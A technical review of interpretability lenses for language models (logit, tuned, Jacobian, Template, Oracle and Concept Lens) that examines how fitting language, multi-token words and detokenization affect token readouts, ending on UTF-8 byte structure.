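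First, they found that each token's average probability under the lens matched its average probability in the model's output. This is weak evidence, because a lens with a free bias term, trained to match the output, should get the averages about right even if the hidden states contained no information. Second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers, which counts against the idea that the lens ranks it highly only because it dominates the loss. But common tokens may share directions in the unembedding, so training on the other common tokens could still raise the probability of "the".

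A third experiment, which uses activation patching, is more convincing for the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. In three of four models, this change occurred near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The lens tracks something that affects behavior in these layers, although it placed the change too late in Llama 3 8B.

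### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with an average derivative. A small change δ to the hidden state at layer l and position t changes the final vector at a later position t′ by approximately Jδ. J is a Jacobian like those in Query Lens, but it covers all the later layers at once, and the lens averages it over a body of text:

```
J_l = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of  d x_final(t') / d x_l(t)
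z   = W_U · Norm(J_l x_l)
```

When J_l is the identity, this is the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so the list can contain words the model might use further on in the text, not just next. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep what a vector usually promotes and remove effects specific to one context.

The derivation of the Jacobian lens has a gap, because the derivative J_l describes the effect of small changes in the hidden state, but the lens multiplies the whole state by it. A first-order approximation would multiply only the difference from a reference state by J_l, then add the output at that reference state. The lens leaves out the reference state and its output, so it doesn't estimate the model's prediction for the current prompt.

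The Anthropic team fitted the lens to 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. To compare the lenses, they used six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars" above, and checked how high that concept ranked in each readout. The concepts were all single tokens; longer words need extensions of the lens, which the next section covers. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on the other four. It beat both other lenses even when fitted on as few as ten prompts. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing where the next token was a period or a line break.

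On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens.

The Jacobian lens, however, predicted the next token less accurately than the other two lenses through most of the network. The team regards this as a strength, since they did not design the lens to predict the output. The readouts were mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and all three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

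In an independent replication attempt, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The original paper also found the Jacobian lens to be a poor next-token predictor. It is more of a problem that the logit lens also did better on tokens one to five positions further ahead, where the Jacobian lens's averaging over future positions should have helped.

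Neither measure tests the main claim in favor of the Jacobian lens, that it recovers intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication used only 30 to 150 fitting texts. The results give good reason not to prefer the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, but they are weaker evidence about large models. The choice of fitting positions also had a large effect on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. Excluding early positions had made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5.

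Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain how the Jacobian lens relates to a map trained to predict the output. Let y be the average of the present and future final vectors, and suppose y is a smooth function of the hidden state x. If x follows a multidimensional bell curve, then

```
average of dy/dx = Cov(y, x) · Cov(x)^(-1)
```

The right side is the slope of the least-squares linear prediction of y from x. The objection to the tuned lens therefore also applies to the Jacobian lens. If later layers turn "France" into "Paris" in many contexts, the average derivative includes this step, and the "France" direction will raise "Paris" in the readout.

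Hidden states do not follow a bell curve exactly, and later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error were largest in early layers, which may explain the noisy early readouts. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size, so a few places in the fitting text can have a large effect on the lens. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average number of places per prompt where an intermediate concept appeared in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1.

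### Applying a fitted lens to one value vector

Researchers fit these lenses to whole hidden states, so a single value vector needs slightly different treatment. Ignoring normalization, we can find its contribution to the tuned lens by subtracting the readout without the neuron from the readout with it:

```
W_U (A (x + m v) + b) − W_U (A x + b) = m · W_U A v
```

Like LayerNorm's bias, this bias cancels, so it does not belong in a neuron's token list. Including it can completely hide the neuron's effect. With A as the identity and b = (0, 4), the toy value vector (1, 0) would score 1 for "dog" and 4 for "the". "The" would also rank first for most other short value vectors.

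| Lens | Scores for value vector v | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U · v | Direct effect |
| Tuned lens | W_U · A v | Change in the lens's guess about the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | W_U · J v | Average first-order total effect, now and at later positions |

Dropping the bias also removes much of the tuned lens's advantage. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the matrix is close to the identity, the tuned lens without the bias would give almost the same token list for a value vector as plain vocabulary projection.

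Another problem is that training does not fully determine the matrix. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained two tuned lenses on GPT-2 Small, one with an unrestricted matrix and one limited to the identity plus a rank-64 correction. At the final layer, the restricted lens matched the model's output almost as well, with a divergence within 7% of the unrestricted lens's. But its matrix was not simply a compressed version of the unrestricted one. Truncating the unrestricted correction to its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) and increased the divergence by 54%.

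Two lenses with quite different matrices can give similar readouts, because their outputs only have to match on hidden states that the model produces. A single value vector is not such a state, so the two lenses could give it different token lists even if both fit the model well. Pettyjohn and colleagues also train lenses directly on the outputs of MLP layers, which brings the fitting data closer to value vectors, but an MLP output is still a sum over thousands of neurons.

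For the Jacobian lens, W_U · J v has a clearer meaning, provided J starts from the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. It is the average rate at which the scores change per unit of activation, before the final normalization. This average still depends on what the later layers do on the fitting text. For example, the toy neuron with value vector (1, 0) might be followed by a second neuron with value vector (−1.5, 0.5) that is active only in some contexts.

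| Token | Second neuron off | Second neuron on | Average, on in 25% of text | Average, on in 75% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| cat | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.575 | −0.075 |
| 犬 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The list starts with "dog" when the lens is fitted to one body of text and with "the" when it is fitted to the other. Neither average equals the neuron's effect in any single context. If a neuron is active only in Hindi, a lens fitted to English text averages over contexts in which the neuron is almost never active.

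### One hidden state, two fitting languages

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the fitting language affects the readout of whole hidden states. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses to 100 English and 100 Chinese texts from C4, a collection of web pages. They applied both lenses to the same hidden states, taken at the last position of 80 prompts and at four layers each of Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For Ministral, they also refitted each language's lens on 100 new texts to measure how much the readout changes when only the sample of texts changes.

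| Prompts with different top tokens (%) | Layer 22 (Qwen: 21) | Layer 26 (Qwen: 24) | Layer 28 (Qwen: 26) | Layer 31 (Qwen: 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Ministral, two English fits | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral, two Chinese fits | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
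| Qwen, English and German | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |

In Ministral, fitting the lens on text in a different language changed the top token on 64% to 100% of prompts, while fitting it on a new sample in the same language changed it on only 1% to 10%. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain most of the difference. He and colleagues did not run the same-language comparison on Qwen, but tripling the number of fitting texts barely changed Qwen's disagreement rates. The German results, which exclude words that look alike in both languages, show that the effect does not require two scripts.

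The type of lens also matters. On Qwen, He and colleagues also fitted maps by ridge regression, a least-squares method related to the tuned lens. The maps fitted to English and Chinese text differed on 24% to 94% of prompts, depending on the layer. Even when both were fitted to English text, the ridge map and the Jacobian lens had different top tokens on 49% to 92% of prompts.

One prompt states in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted to English text ranks "London" first, and the lens fitted to Chinese text ranks 伦敦 (London) first. Both lenses are applied to the same vector, so the difference in language comes entirely from the lens, and you can't tell from either token alone which language the model works in.

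To see how often this happens, He and colleagues identified the most common script among each prompt's top tokens across the layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, it was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one. This split did not appear on control prompts where both languages use the same answer token, such as a digit. The split was less common with 300 fitting texts per lens, although the two lenses' top tokens still differed about as often. The original Jacobian lens used about 1,000 texts, so 39 out of 80 may overstate how often the script would depend on the fitting language with that many texts.

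A likely cause is that later layers respond differently in different languages. A vector that encodes London may usually make the model more likely to output 伦敦 in Chinese text and "London" in English text. Averaging derivatives over text in one language would build that language's conversion into the lens. He and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

### Shared features behind different tokens

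Two different top tokens can have similar reasons for their high scores. To find out, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, which splits scores into contributions from features that many tokens share. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, not on hidden states as is usual. The autoencoder approximates each row as the average row plus a weighted sum of at most 256 feature directions:

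```
row_t   = average row + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + ... + remainder
score_t = h · average row + c_1 (h · d_1) + c_2 (h · d_2) + ... + h · remainder
```

Here h is the vector after the lens's map and normalization. Each term in the second line is one feature's contribution to the score, and the terms add up to it exactly.

In the three-dimensional toy vocabulary, the rows for "dog" and 犬 are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1). Ignoring the average row, we can describe both with a dog feature (1, 0, 0) and a language feature (0, 0, 1). Suppose an English-fitted lens turns a hidden state into (2, −1, 0) and a Chinese-fitted lens turns it into (2, −1, 1). The first lens ranks "dog" highest, with a score of 2 that comes entirely from the dog feature. The second ranks 犬 highest, with a score of 2.6, 1.6 from the dog feature and 1 from the language feature. The top tokens differ, but the dog feature contributes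 most to both scores.

The real lenses often behave like this. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts. The same feature contributed most to both top scores on 75% of all prompts, including those where the top tokens agreed. When the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral.

A single feature contributes only a small part of a score. It typically took 65 to 107 features to account for 80% of the total absolute contributions to the difference between two tokens' scores, so He and colleagues also compared the complete sets of contributions by cosine similarity. The average similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese fits in both models, 0.98 to 0.99 between Ministral fits in the same language, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same type of task.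 Lenses fitted to different languages thus share a good deal of content, but the fitting text still changes how much each feature contributes.

The reliability of these comparisons depends on how well the features reconstruct the scores. In a test on 8,009 score differences from six models, He and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it had the right sign and an error below half the true difference. The method succeeded in 72% to 81% of cases, at least 9 percentage points more than the best alternative for each model. The features also separate word senses that share one token. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", "bug" scores far above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, mostly because of features related to software defects.

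However, the features are not a neutral standard. When He and colleagues retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, it recovered only 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier runs agreed on. They also used English passages to decide which rows to sample more often and which scores to preserve. The reconstruction may therefore be better for common English tokens than for Chinese ones, even though the features do not depend on the text used to fit the lenses.

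### Indic-TunedLens

If the fitting language affects the readout so much, fitting a lens on text in the languages under study seems an obvious improvement. *Indic-TunedLens* (Panchal, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) does this for Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. It trains a tuned lens with one translator per layer, shared across eleven languages: Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. It evaluates the lens on translated questions from the knowledge test MMLU in every language except Punjabi, with 215 to 277 questions per language.

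The main measure is how often the lens's top token matches the model's top token at the final layer. For most of the Indian languages, the logit lens matched less than 2% of the time through layer 15. The fitted lens matched 11% of the time for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1, and stayed between 3% and 6% for the Indian languages in the middle layers. It also ranked the correct tokens somewhat higher on average. The largest gains in agreement, about 4 to 6 percentage points for Bengali, Hindi and Nepali, were mostly in the early layers.

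Panchal and colleagues conclude that the new lens better captures how the model processes languages with complex word structure. Their design cannot establish this, because the score is closely tied to the training objective. A lens trained to match the final output on Hindi text should match it more often on Hindi questions, even if it has only learned which Hindi tokens are common. There is a hint of this in the results, since agreement was higher at layer 1 than in the middle layers, where the model has processed more context. English, whose word structure is much simpler, had the highest agreement at layer 1, at 13%.

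The logit lens is also the wrong baseline for a claim about language, because it has no fitted map. Panchal and colleagues compare their lens with a standard, English-oriented tuned lens on only one Hindi question. There, the standard lens's predictions were more uncertain and leaned toward English tokens, while the new lens returned more meaningful Hindi tokens. Given the results from Qwen and Ministral, we would expect such a difference even if both lenses captured the content of the hidden state equally well.

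The logit lens's agreement with the model's output peaks at layer 27, then drops sharply at the final layer. It should be perfect there, because the lens should be identical to the model's output at that layer. Panchal and colleagues do not explain the drop.

A better test would fit one lens to English text and another to an equal amount of Hindi text, then evaluate each on both languages. It would include a version with only the bias term, to measure how well a lens can score without using the hidden state. It would also ablate the directions that each lens associates with a concept, as the Anthropic team did, and check which ablation changes the model's Hindi answers more.

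## Words split into several tokens

A fitted lens changes the map applied before the unembedding, but the unembedding still has one row per token, so a concept whose name spans several tokens can appear on the lens's token list only in pieces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two examples. On a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned "black" and "ext", the latter presumably the start of "extort". On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

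### One first token, many words

Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "black", (0, 1, 0) for "hole" and (0, 0, 1) for "coffee". A model about to write "black hole" might have the final vector (3, 1, 0), and one about to write "black coffee" might have (3, 0, 1). "Black" scores 3 both times, and the second-highest token shows which phrase is coming. But the training objective doesn't require the two vectors to differ. The model chooses between "hole" and "coffee" one step later, when "black" is part of its input, so the vector could be (3, 0, 0) in both cases.

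Adding the rows of the pieces does not help either. "Black" plus "hole" gives (1, 1, 0) in either order, and a text about a black cat in a hole could produce the same sum. The Anthropic team that introduced the Jacobian lens notes that the lens shows "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", and that the reader has to notice that they belong together.

The team also tested 126 questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts and much worse on longer ones, and averaging the scores of a word's pieces brought no improvement. (In some scripts even a single character can take several tokens, as the next section explains.)

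### Three neurons for "blackmail"

A neuron can contribute to a split word at different moments. The table describes three hypothetical neurons for a tokenizer that splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail".

| The neuron's role | Where it is active | Likely top of its token list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the word | Just before the word | "black", perhaps with "ext" and "threat" |
| Continuing the word | At "black", once the model has written it | "mail", perhaps with other endings such as "list" and "board" |
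| Representing the whole word | In passages about blackmail, even where no piece is due | Related single tokens such as "threat" and "secret", or no clear theme |

Someone who saw only the lists might label the starting neuron "colors" and the continuing neuron "post". Leading spaces are a clue, because many tokenizers have one token for "mail" as a separate word, which includes the space, and another for "mail" as the end of a word. Readers can't see this difference if the list is printed without the spaces.

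A neuron that represents the whole word is the hardest to recognize. If it acts mainly through later layers, its list of top tokens may not include either piece of the word. Examining the texts that activate it and measuring its total effect at later positions would help identify it.

### How models reassemble split words

The whole-word neuron is hypothetical, but there is good evidence that models combine a word's input tokens into a whole-word representation. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studied this process, known as detokenization, mainly in Llama2-7B.

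They first tested whether the model distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping those that typically begin or end words in those positions. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was near chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. For longer words, it reached only 61% from the state at the second-to-last token, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

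In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at the last piece matched the original token. They used a logit lens with the input embedding in place of the unembedding, to identify the word in the input rather than the next one. The original word ranked first for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When typos caused the split, this rate peaked at about 40%.

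The choice between the input and output embedding matrices matters for neurons too. A neuron that helps rebuild "cats" at the piece "ts" should have a value vector close to the input row for "cats". In an untied model, a token's input and output rows can be almost perpendicular, so the usual token list, which is computed from the output rows, might not contain "cats".

Words that the tokenizer always splits into several tokens have no row in either matrix. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model generate text from it. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the state from the word's last token in place of X. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model generated all of the word's tokens in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words, it failed to do so with the state from any layer.

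Guessing the word from its last token cannot explain most of the successes, because the state contains only that token at the start and the success rate rose sharply only around layers 3 and 4.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether MLP layers supply the whole word. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs that matched the whole word (in about 5% of layers), and removed them. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. The method itself produces part of this contrast, because it uses the same kind of lens to select the outputs and to measure the result.

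A behavioral test avoids this problem. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. It got 88% right without ablation, 74% after random ablations and 41% after removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name.

Attention seems to contribute earlier. In 5,571 two-token words, the last piece attended strongly to the piece before it in the first two or three layers, but little after that. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Feucht and colleagues, provides similar evidence. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, it found that the state at the last piece of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers. This loss is compatible with the Patchscopes result if the model can spell out a word from a representation of the whole word, without a separate record of its pieces.

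### Lookup or composition

Kaplan and colleagues describe the process as a lookup in which attention gathers the pieces and the MLP layers then retrieve the word from an internal lexicon. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) disputes the second step.

Its experiments also use artificially split words. A split counts as successful if the late hidden state resembles that of the intact word, and this depends heavily on where the split falls. Llama2-7B treats "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

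The researchers then paired successful splits with failed ones. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", succeeds, while "error", split into "err" and "or", fails. Since the last piece is the same, any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final representation 53% of the way to that of "poor". For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

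This division of labor appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers for two-token words, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama2-7B, the process was mostly complete by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words.

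The case against a lookup rests on a scaling test. As the factor multiplying the MLP output increased from 0 to 1, the representation improved smoothly, with no threshold, and the paper concludes that this rules out retrieval of a discrete entry. That conclusion seems too strong. If the MLP had looked up a complete word vector, scaling that vector up would also bring the result smoothly closer to the word. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test. Under both accounts, early layers build a representation of the whole word at its last token, which is the point that matters most for token lists.

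It is less certain how far this extends to ordinary text. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, which excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, and all the words tested were English. Neither paper isolates single neurons, so a whole MLP layer may assemble a word without any one neuron representing it.

### Giving longer words their own directions

If a model forms one vector for a split word, researchers can use that vector to give the word its own row in the input and output embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues did this for Llama2-7B by taking the hidden state at the earliest layer where Patchscopes succeeded and mapping it to both embeddings. They trained a small correction for the new rows and left the rest of the model unchanged.

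On English Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% when each new row was the average of its pieces' rows. On Arabic Wikipedia, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. Adding such rows to the unembedding could allow a token list to contain whole words that the tokenizer splits.

Template Lens, which the Anthropic team introduced together with the Jacobian lens, also assigns one direction to each word but derives it from contexts where the word is about to appear. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The team averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages and computed:

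```
t_w = (Σ + λI)^(-1) · (average state before w − average state before all words)
```

Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes the inversion. Under standard statistical assumptions, the resulting direction best separates contexts leading up to w from other contexts. Projecting the blackmail transcript onto these directions returned "blackmail" in full. Performance was about the same for words of one to four tokens. On a question about the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, replacing the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

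Like the tuned lens, the method sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step. Some words appeared near the top of many lists where they did not belong, so the team had to filter them out. At the final layer, the model's actual next word was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the word was in the vocabulary.

Template Lens can only return words that someone has listed in advance. Oracle Lens removes this restriction by training two more models. The first, the reconstructor, learns to turn any short phrase into a template direction. The second, the oracle, receives a hidden state and proposes phrases. Training rewards it if a weighted sum of the phrases' directions is close to the original state.

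On the blackmail transcript, one of the phrases was "blackmail him by revealing". In experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the hidden states after rescaling, so they leave out most of what the states contain.

### Concept Lens

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) look for a method that uses less compute and needs neither a fixed list nor trained helper models. Their Concept Lens starts from an existing lens and has two stages.

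The first stage searches for candidates by taking up to 60 tokens from the lens's top 100 and treating each as the possible start of a phrase. The model under study receives the original prompt, a sentence saying that the reader "will think a concept:", and one of these tokens. It then extends the token to at most four tokens in total. If the lens returns "black" on a question about objects that trap light, the resulting phrases might include "black hole" and "black body". The search keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

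The second stage derives a vector for each candidate from a fixed text, the carrier prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to remember the concept, then the concept's name, then the sentence "Fact: The capital of France is Paris." Only the concept varies, so any difference between the hidden states in the sentence about Paris must come from it. The method subtracts the average state at each position and combines the results into one vector, v_C. The model processes the words in order in this stage, so "black hole" and "hole black" can produce different vectors.

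Candidates and ordinary tokens then compete in one ranking. With h for the hidden state under study, J for the Jacobian lens's matrix and u_w for the unembedding row of token w, the scores are, apart from a factor common to all entries:

```
score(concept C) = cos( Norm(J v_C), Norm(J h) )
score(token w)   = cos( u_w,         Norm(J h) )
```

A neuron's value vector could also replace h in the formula. The candidate search is harder to apply to neurons because it needs a prompt, which a neuron doesn't have. A researcher could take candidates from the texts that activate the neuron, but Gong and colleagues tested only hidden states.

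To check whether the carrier prompt preserves a word's identity, it was tested on 500 single-token words that had each been split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector derived for each split word was compared with the Jacobian lens's directions for all 500 original words. The correct word ranked first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models, compared with at most 66.8% when using only the first fragment's direction or the average of both fragments' directions.

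Comparing against only 500 words makes the task easier, but in three of the models a similar test against the complete vocabulary still put the right word in the top ten at least 99.6% of the time. The carrier prompt therefore reliably turns a split word into a vector, but these tests don't show whether that vector matches something in another hidden state.

### Found or supplied candidates

Gong and colleagues tested the whole method on 2,400 clozes, sentences that describe a concept without naming it and leave one of its properties to be filled in. One cloze describes an object with gravity strong enough to trap light and leaves out the name of the boundary around it. To answer "event horizon", the model should first arrive at "black hole".

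They used both the Jacobian lens and R-lens, a variant that changes how derivatives pass backward through the layers to improve early readouts. A trial succeeded if the concept reached the top ten at any of the 26 to 52 layers they examined in each model. On average, the Jacobian lens succeeded on 36.6% of clozes and R-lens on 54.5%, compared with 21.7% for their own version of Template Lens.

In a second condition, they added the correct concept to the list of candidates.

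| Concept in the top ten (%) | Jacobian lens, found | Jacobian lens, supplied | R-lens, found | R-lens, supplied | Template Lens, own list | Template Lens, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 91.9 | 61.9 | 95.9 | 19.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 90.9 | 52.6 | 90.6 | 22.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 98.8 | 55.7 | 90.5 | 21.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 80.2 | 40.3 | 90.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 |
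| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 80.8 |

When the concept is supplied, the Jacobian lens and R-lens both average about 90%, so R-lens's advantage comes almost entirely from better candidates. Template Lens also does much better with the concept supplied than with its own list of 38,400 entries, which contained only 25.7% of the concepts.

Taking the best of many layers raises all these rates, though a random ranking under the same rule would succeed in well under 1% of trials. Rates at a single layer can be far lower. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the only layer where a public version of Oracle Lens allowed a direct comparison, Concept Lens found 1.1% of concepts with the Jacobian lens and 2.8% with R-lens, while Oracle Lens mentioned 2.2%. Gong and colleagues explain that this layer comes just before the ones where concepts become readable.

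The wording of the prompt also matters. With about 1,500 of the clozes rephrased in three ways, each ending in a request for only the answer, the rate for Qwen3-14B with the Jacobian lens was between 0.3% and 4.2%. Under these prompts, the model may not form the intermediate concept, or may form it somewhere the lens does not cover.

### What the decoder already knows

A common objection to methods that let a language model describe a vector is that the model may supply familiar word associations that the vector does not hold. Suppose a text mentions a blue banana, and a researcher copies the hidden state into a prompt that asks for the banana's color. The model might answer "yellow" because it associates bananas with that color. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that such associations can override the information in the copied state. For split words,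 the model could produce "black hole" from a state that holds only "black" and a weak association with astronomy.

Oracle Lens offers some protection, because training rewards phrases for reconstructing the state rather than for sounding plausible. The reconstructor is also frozen while the oracle learns, so the two cannot jointly learn a private code.

Concept Lens separates the guess from the score, so the objection applies only to the candidate search, where it is strong. The original prompt describes the concept in detail, and given that prompt and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. Gong and colleagues also ran the search without any token from the lens. With R-lens scoring, the concept still reached the top ten in 47.2% of clozes on average, compared with 54.5% for the full method. In Qwen3.6-27B, leaving the lens out of the search raised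 the rate from 40.3% to 52.8%. Much of the method's success in finding concepts therefore comes from the model's ability to guess them from the prompt.

The scoring stage depends on the hidden state. Each cloze has a partner about the same property of a different concept. Gong and colleagues selected pairs for which the search had found both concepts, kept the candidates and their vectors fixed, and swapped the two hidden states at one chosen layer. Before the swap, a cloze's own concept appeared in the top ten between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. Afterward it appeared 10% of the time or less, whereas a score based only on familiar associations would not have changed.

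However, ranking candidates by the probability the model assigns them as text, without using any hidden state, did nearly as well in three of the five models. In Llama-3.3-70B, this ranking put 88.1% of the concepts in the top ten, compared with 90.0% for Concept Lens, which used many layers.

A harder test of Concept Lens uses pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, so the first token alone cannot distinguish them. A pair counted as correct only if each cloze's hidden state favored its own concept over the other. Concept Lens got 19 to 26 of 37 pairs right, depending on the model, compared with about nine expected from independent coin flips.

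### Swapping concepts

Gong and colleagues used the same vectors to test whether the model uses the concept to find the answer. While the model processed one cloze, they removed the direction for its concept from the hidden states near the end of the prompt and added the direction for the partner cloze's concept, at the strength measured when the model processed the partner. If the model uses the concept this way, its answer should change to the partner's.

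With the Jacobian lens, the partner's answer entered the top ten in 28% to 60% of trials, and in 16% to 59% of trials the original answer also dropped out. R-lens gave similar results. Adding random directions of the same strength produced both changes in less than 2% of trials. Removing the original concept without adding another rarely made the partner's answer appear, so general damage does not explain the effect.

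A top-ten criterion is lenient, because the model may meet it and still give its old answer or a different one. A vector derived from the words "black hole" may also make "event horizon" more likely directly, without the model using the concept of a black hole. To check, one could add the same direction to prompts that ask for different properties of a black hole and see whether the answer changes with the question.

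### Chinese meta-tokens in Qwen

Whether a concept has its own row depends on the language. Qwen's vocabulary contains 什么意思 ("what does this mean") as a single token, while the English phrase takes several. Researchers who applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B found Chinese entries like this on the lists for English prompts. They call them meta-tokens because the entries seem to describe how the model is processing a text rather than its subject.

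什么意思 ("what does it mean") appears on puns, poems and other text whose meaning is not obvious. Steering the model away from this token and three similar ones made it recognize wordplay less often. It had identified "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when steered it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Another entry, 大概率 ("most likely"), appears on open-ended questions, and steering away from it made the model more likely to commit to one answer. Steering along random directions had little effect in either case. Removing the component along the 什么意思 directions, without pushing further, generally changed nothing, so the evidence comes from steering alone.

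The lens may return 什么意思 because no English token means "what does this mean", which is a simpler explanation than that Qwen thinks about ambiguity in Chinese. No English entry could have taken its place, whatever language the model works in. The steering results show that a direction affects behavior, but they don't establish that the direction is Chinese. Where a suitable Latin-script token exists, it can appear. For example, on questions about least common multiples, the lens returns "gcd", for the greatest common divisor, which one common method of solving them uses.

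Token splitting explains 大概率 less well, since "probably" and "likely" are almost certainly single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. The text used to fit the lens is also an unlikely cause because it was mainly English. The Chinese token may match this kind of hedging more closely, its unembedding row may have a larger norm, or the model's state may lean toward Chinese here.

Nobody knows how common meta-tokens are. An automated search through several kinds of text, including Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, found only a handful of meta-tokens that were not predictable from the context.

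Template Lens or Concept Lens could provide a fairer comparison by giving "what does this mean" its own direction and ranking it against 什么意思 on the same hidden states. If the English phrase ranked just as high, the Chinese entry would be evidence about Qwen's tokenizer, but little evidence about the language of its intermediate states. If the English phrase ranked consistently lower, even after controlling for how well each direction was estimated, the vocabulary alone could not explain the Chinese entry.

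## Bytes, characters and non-Latin scripts

An English word without its own token still breaks into readable pieces. In many other scripts, the pieces can be smaller than a character, so a token list may contain entries that are not readable text in any language.

### From characters to bytes

Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, and UTF-8 writes that number as one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte, and *FLEXITOKENS* (2025) gives two for Russian letters and three for Telugu characters. Each of the 256 possible byte values has a fixed role:

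| Byte values (hexadecimal) | Role | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| 00–7F | A complete character, such as an unaccented letter or a digit | 128 |
| 80–BF | A later byte of a longer character | 64 |
| C2–DF | First of two bytes | 30 |
| E0–EF | First of three bytes | 16 |
| F0–F4 | First of four bytes | 5 |
| C0, C1, F5–FF | None, because valid UTF-8 never contains them | 13 |

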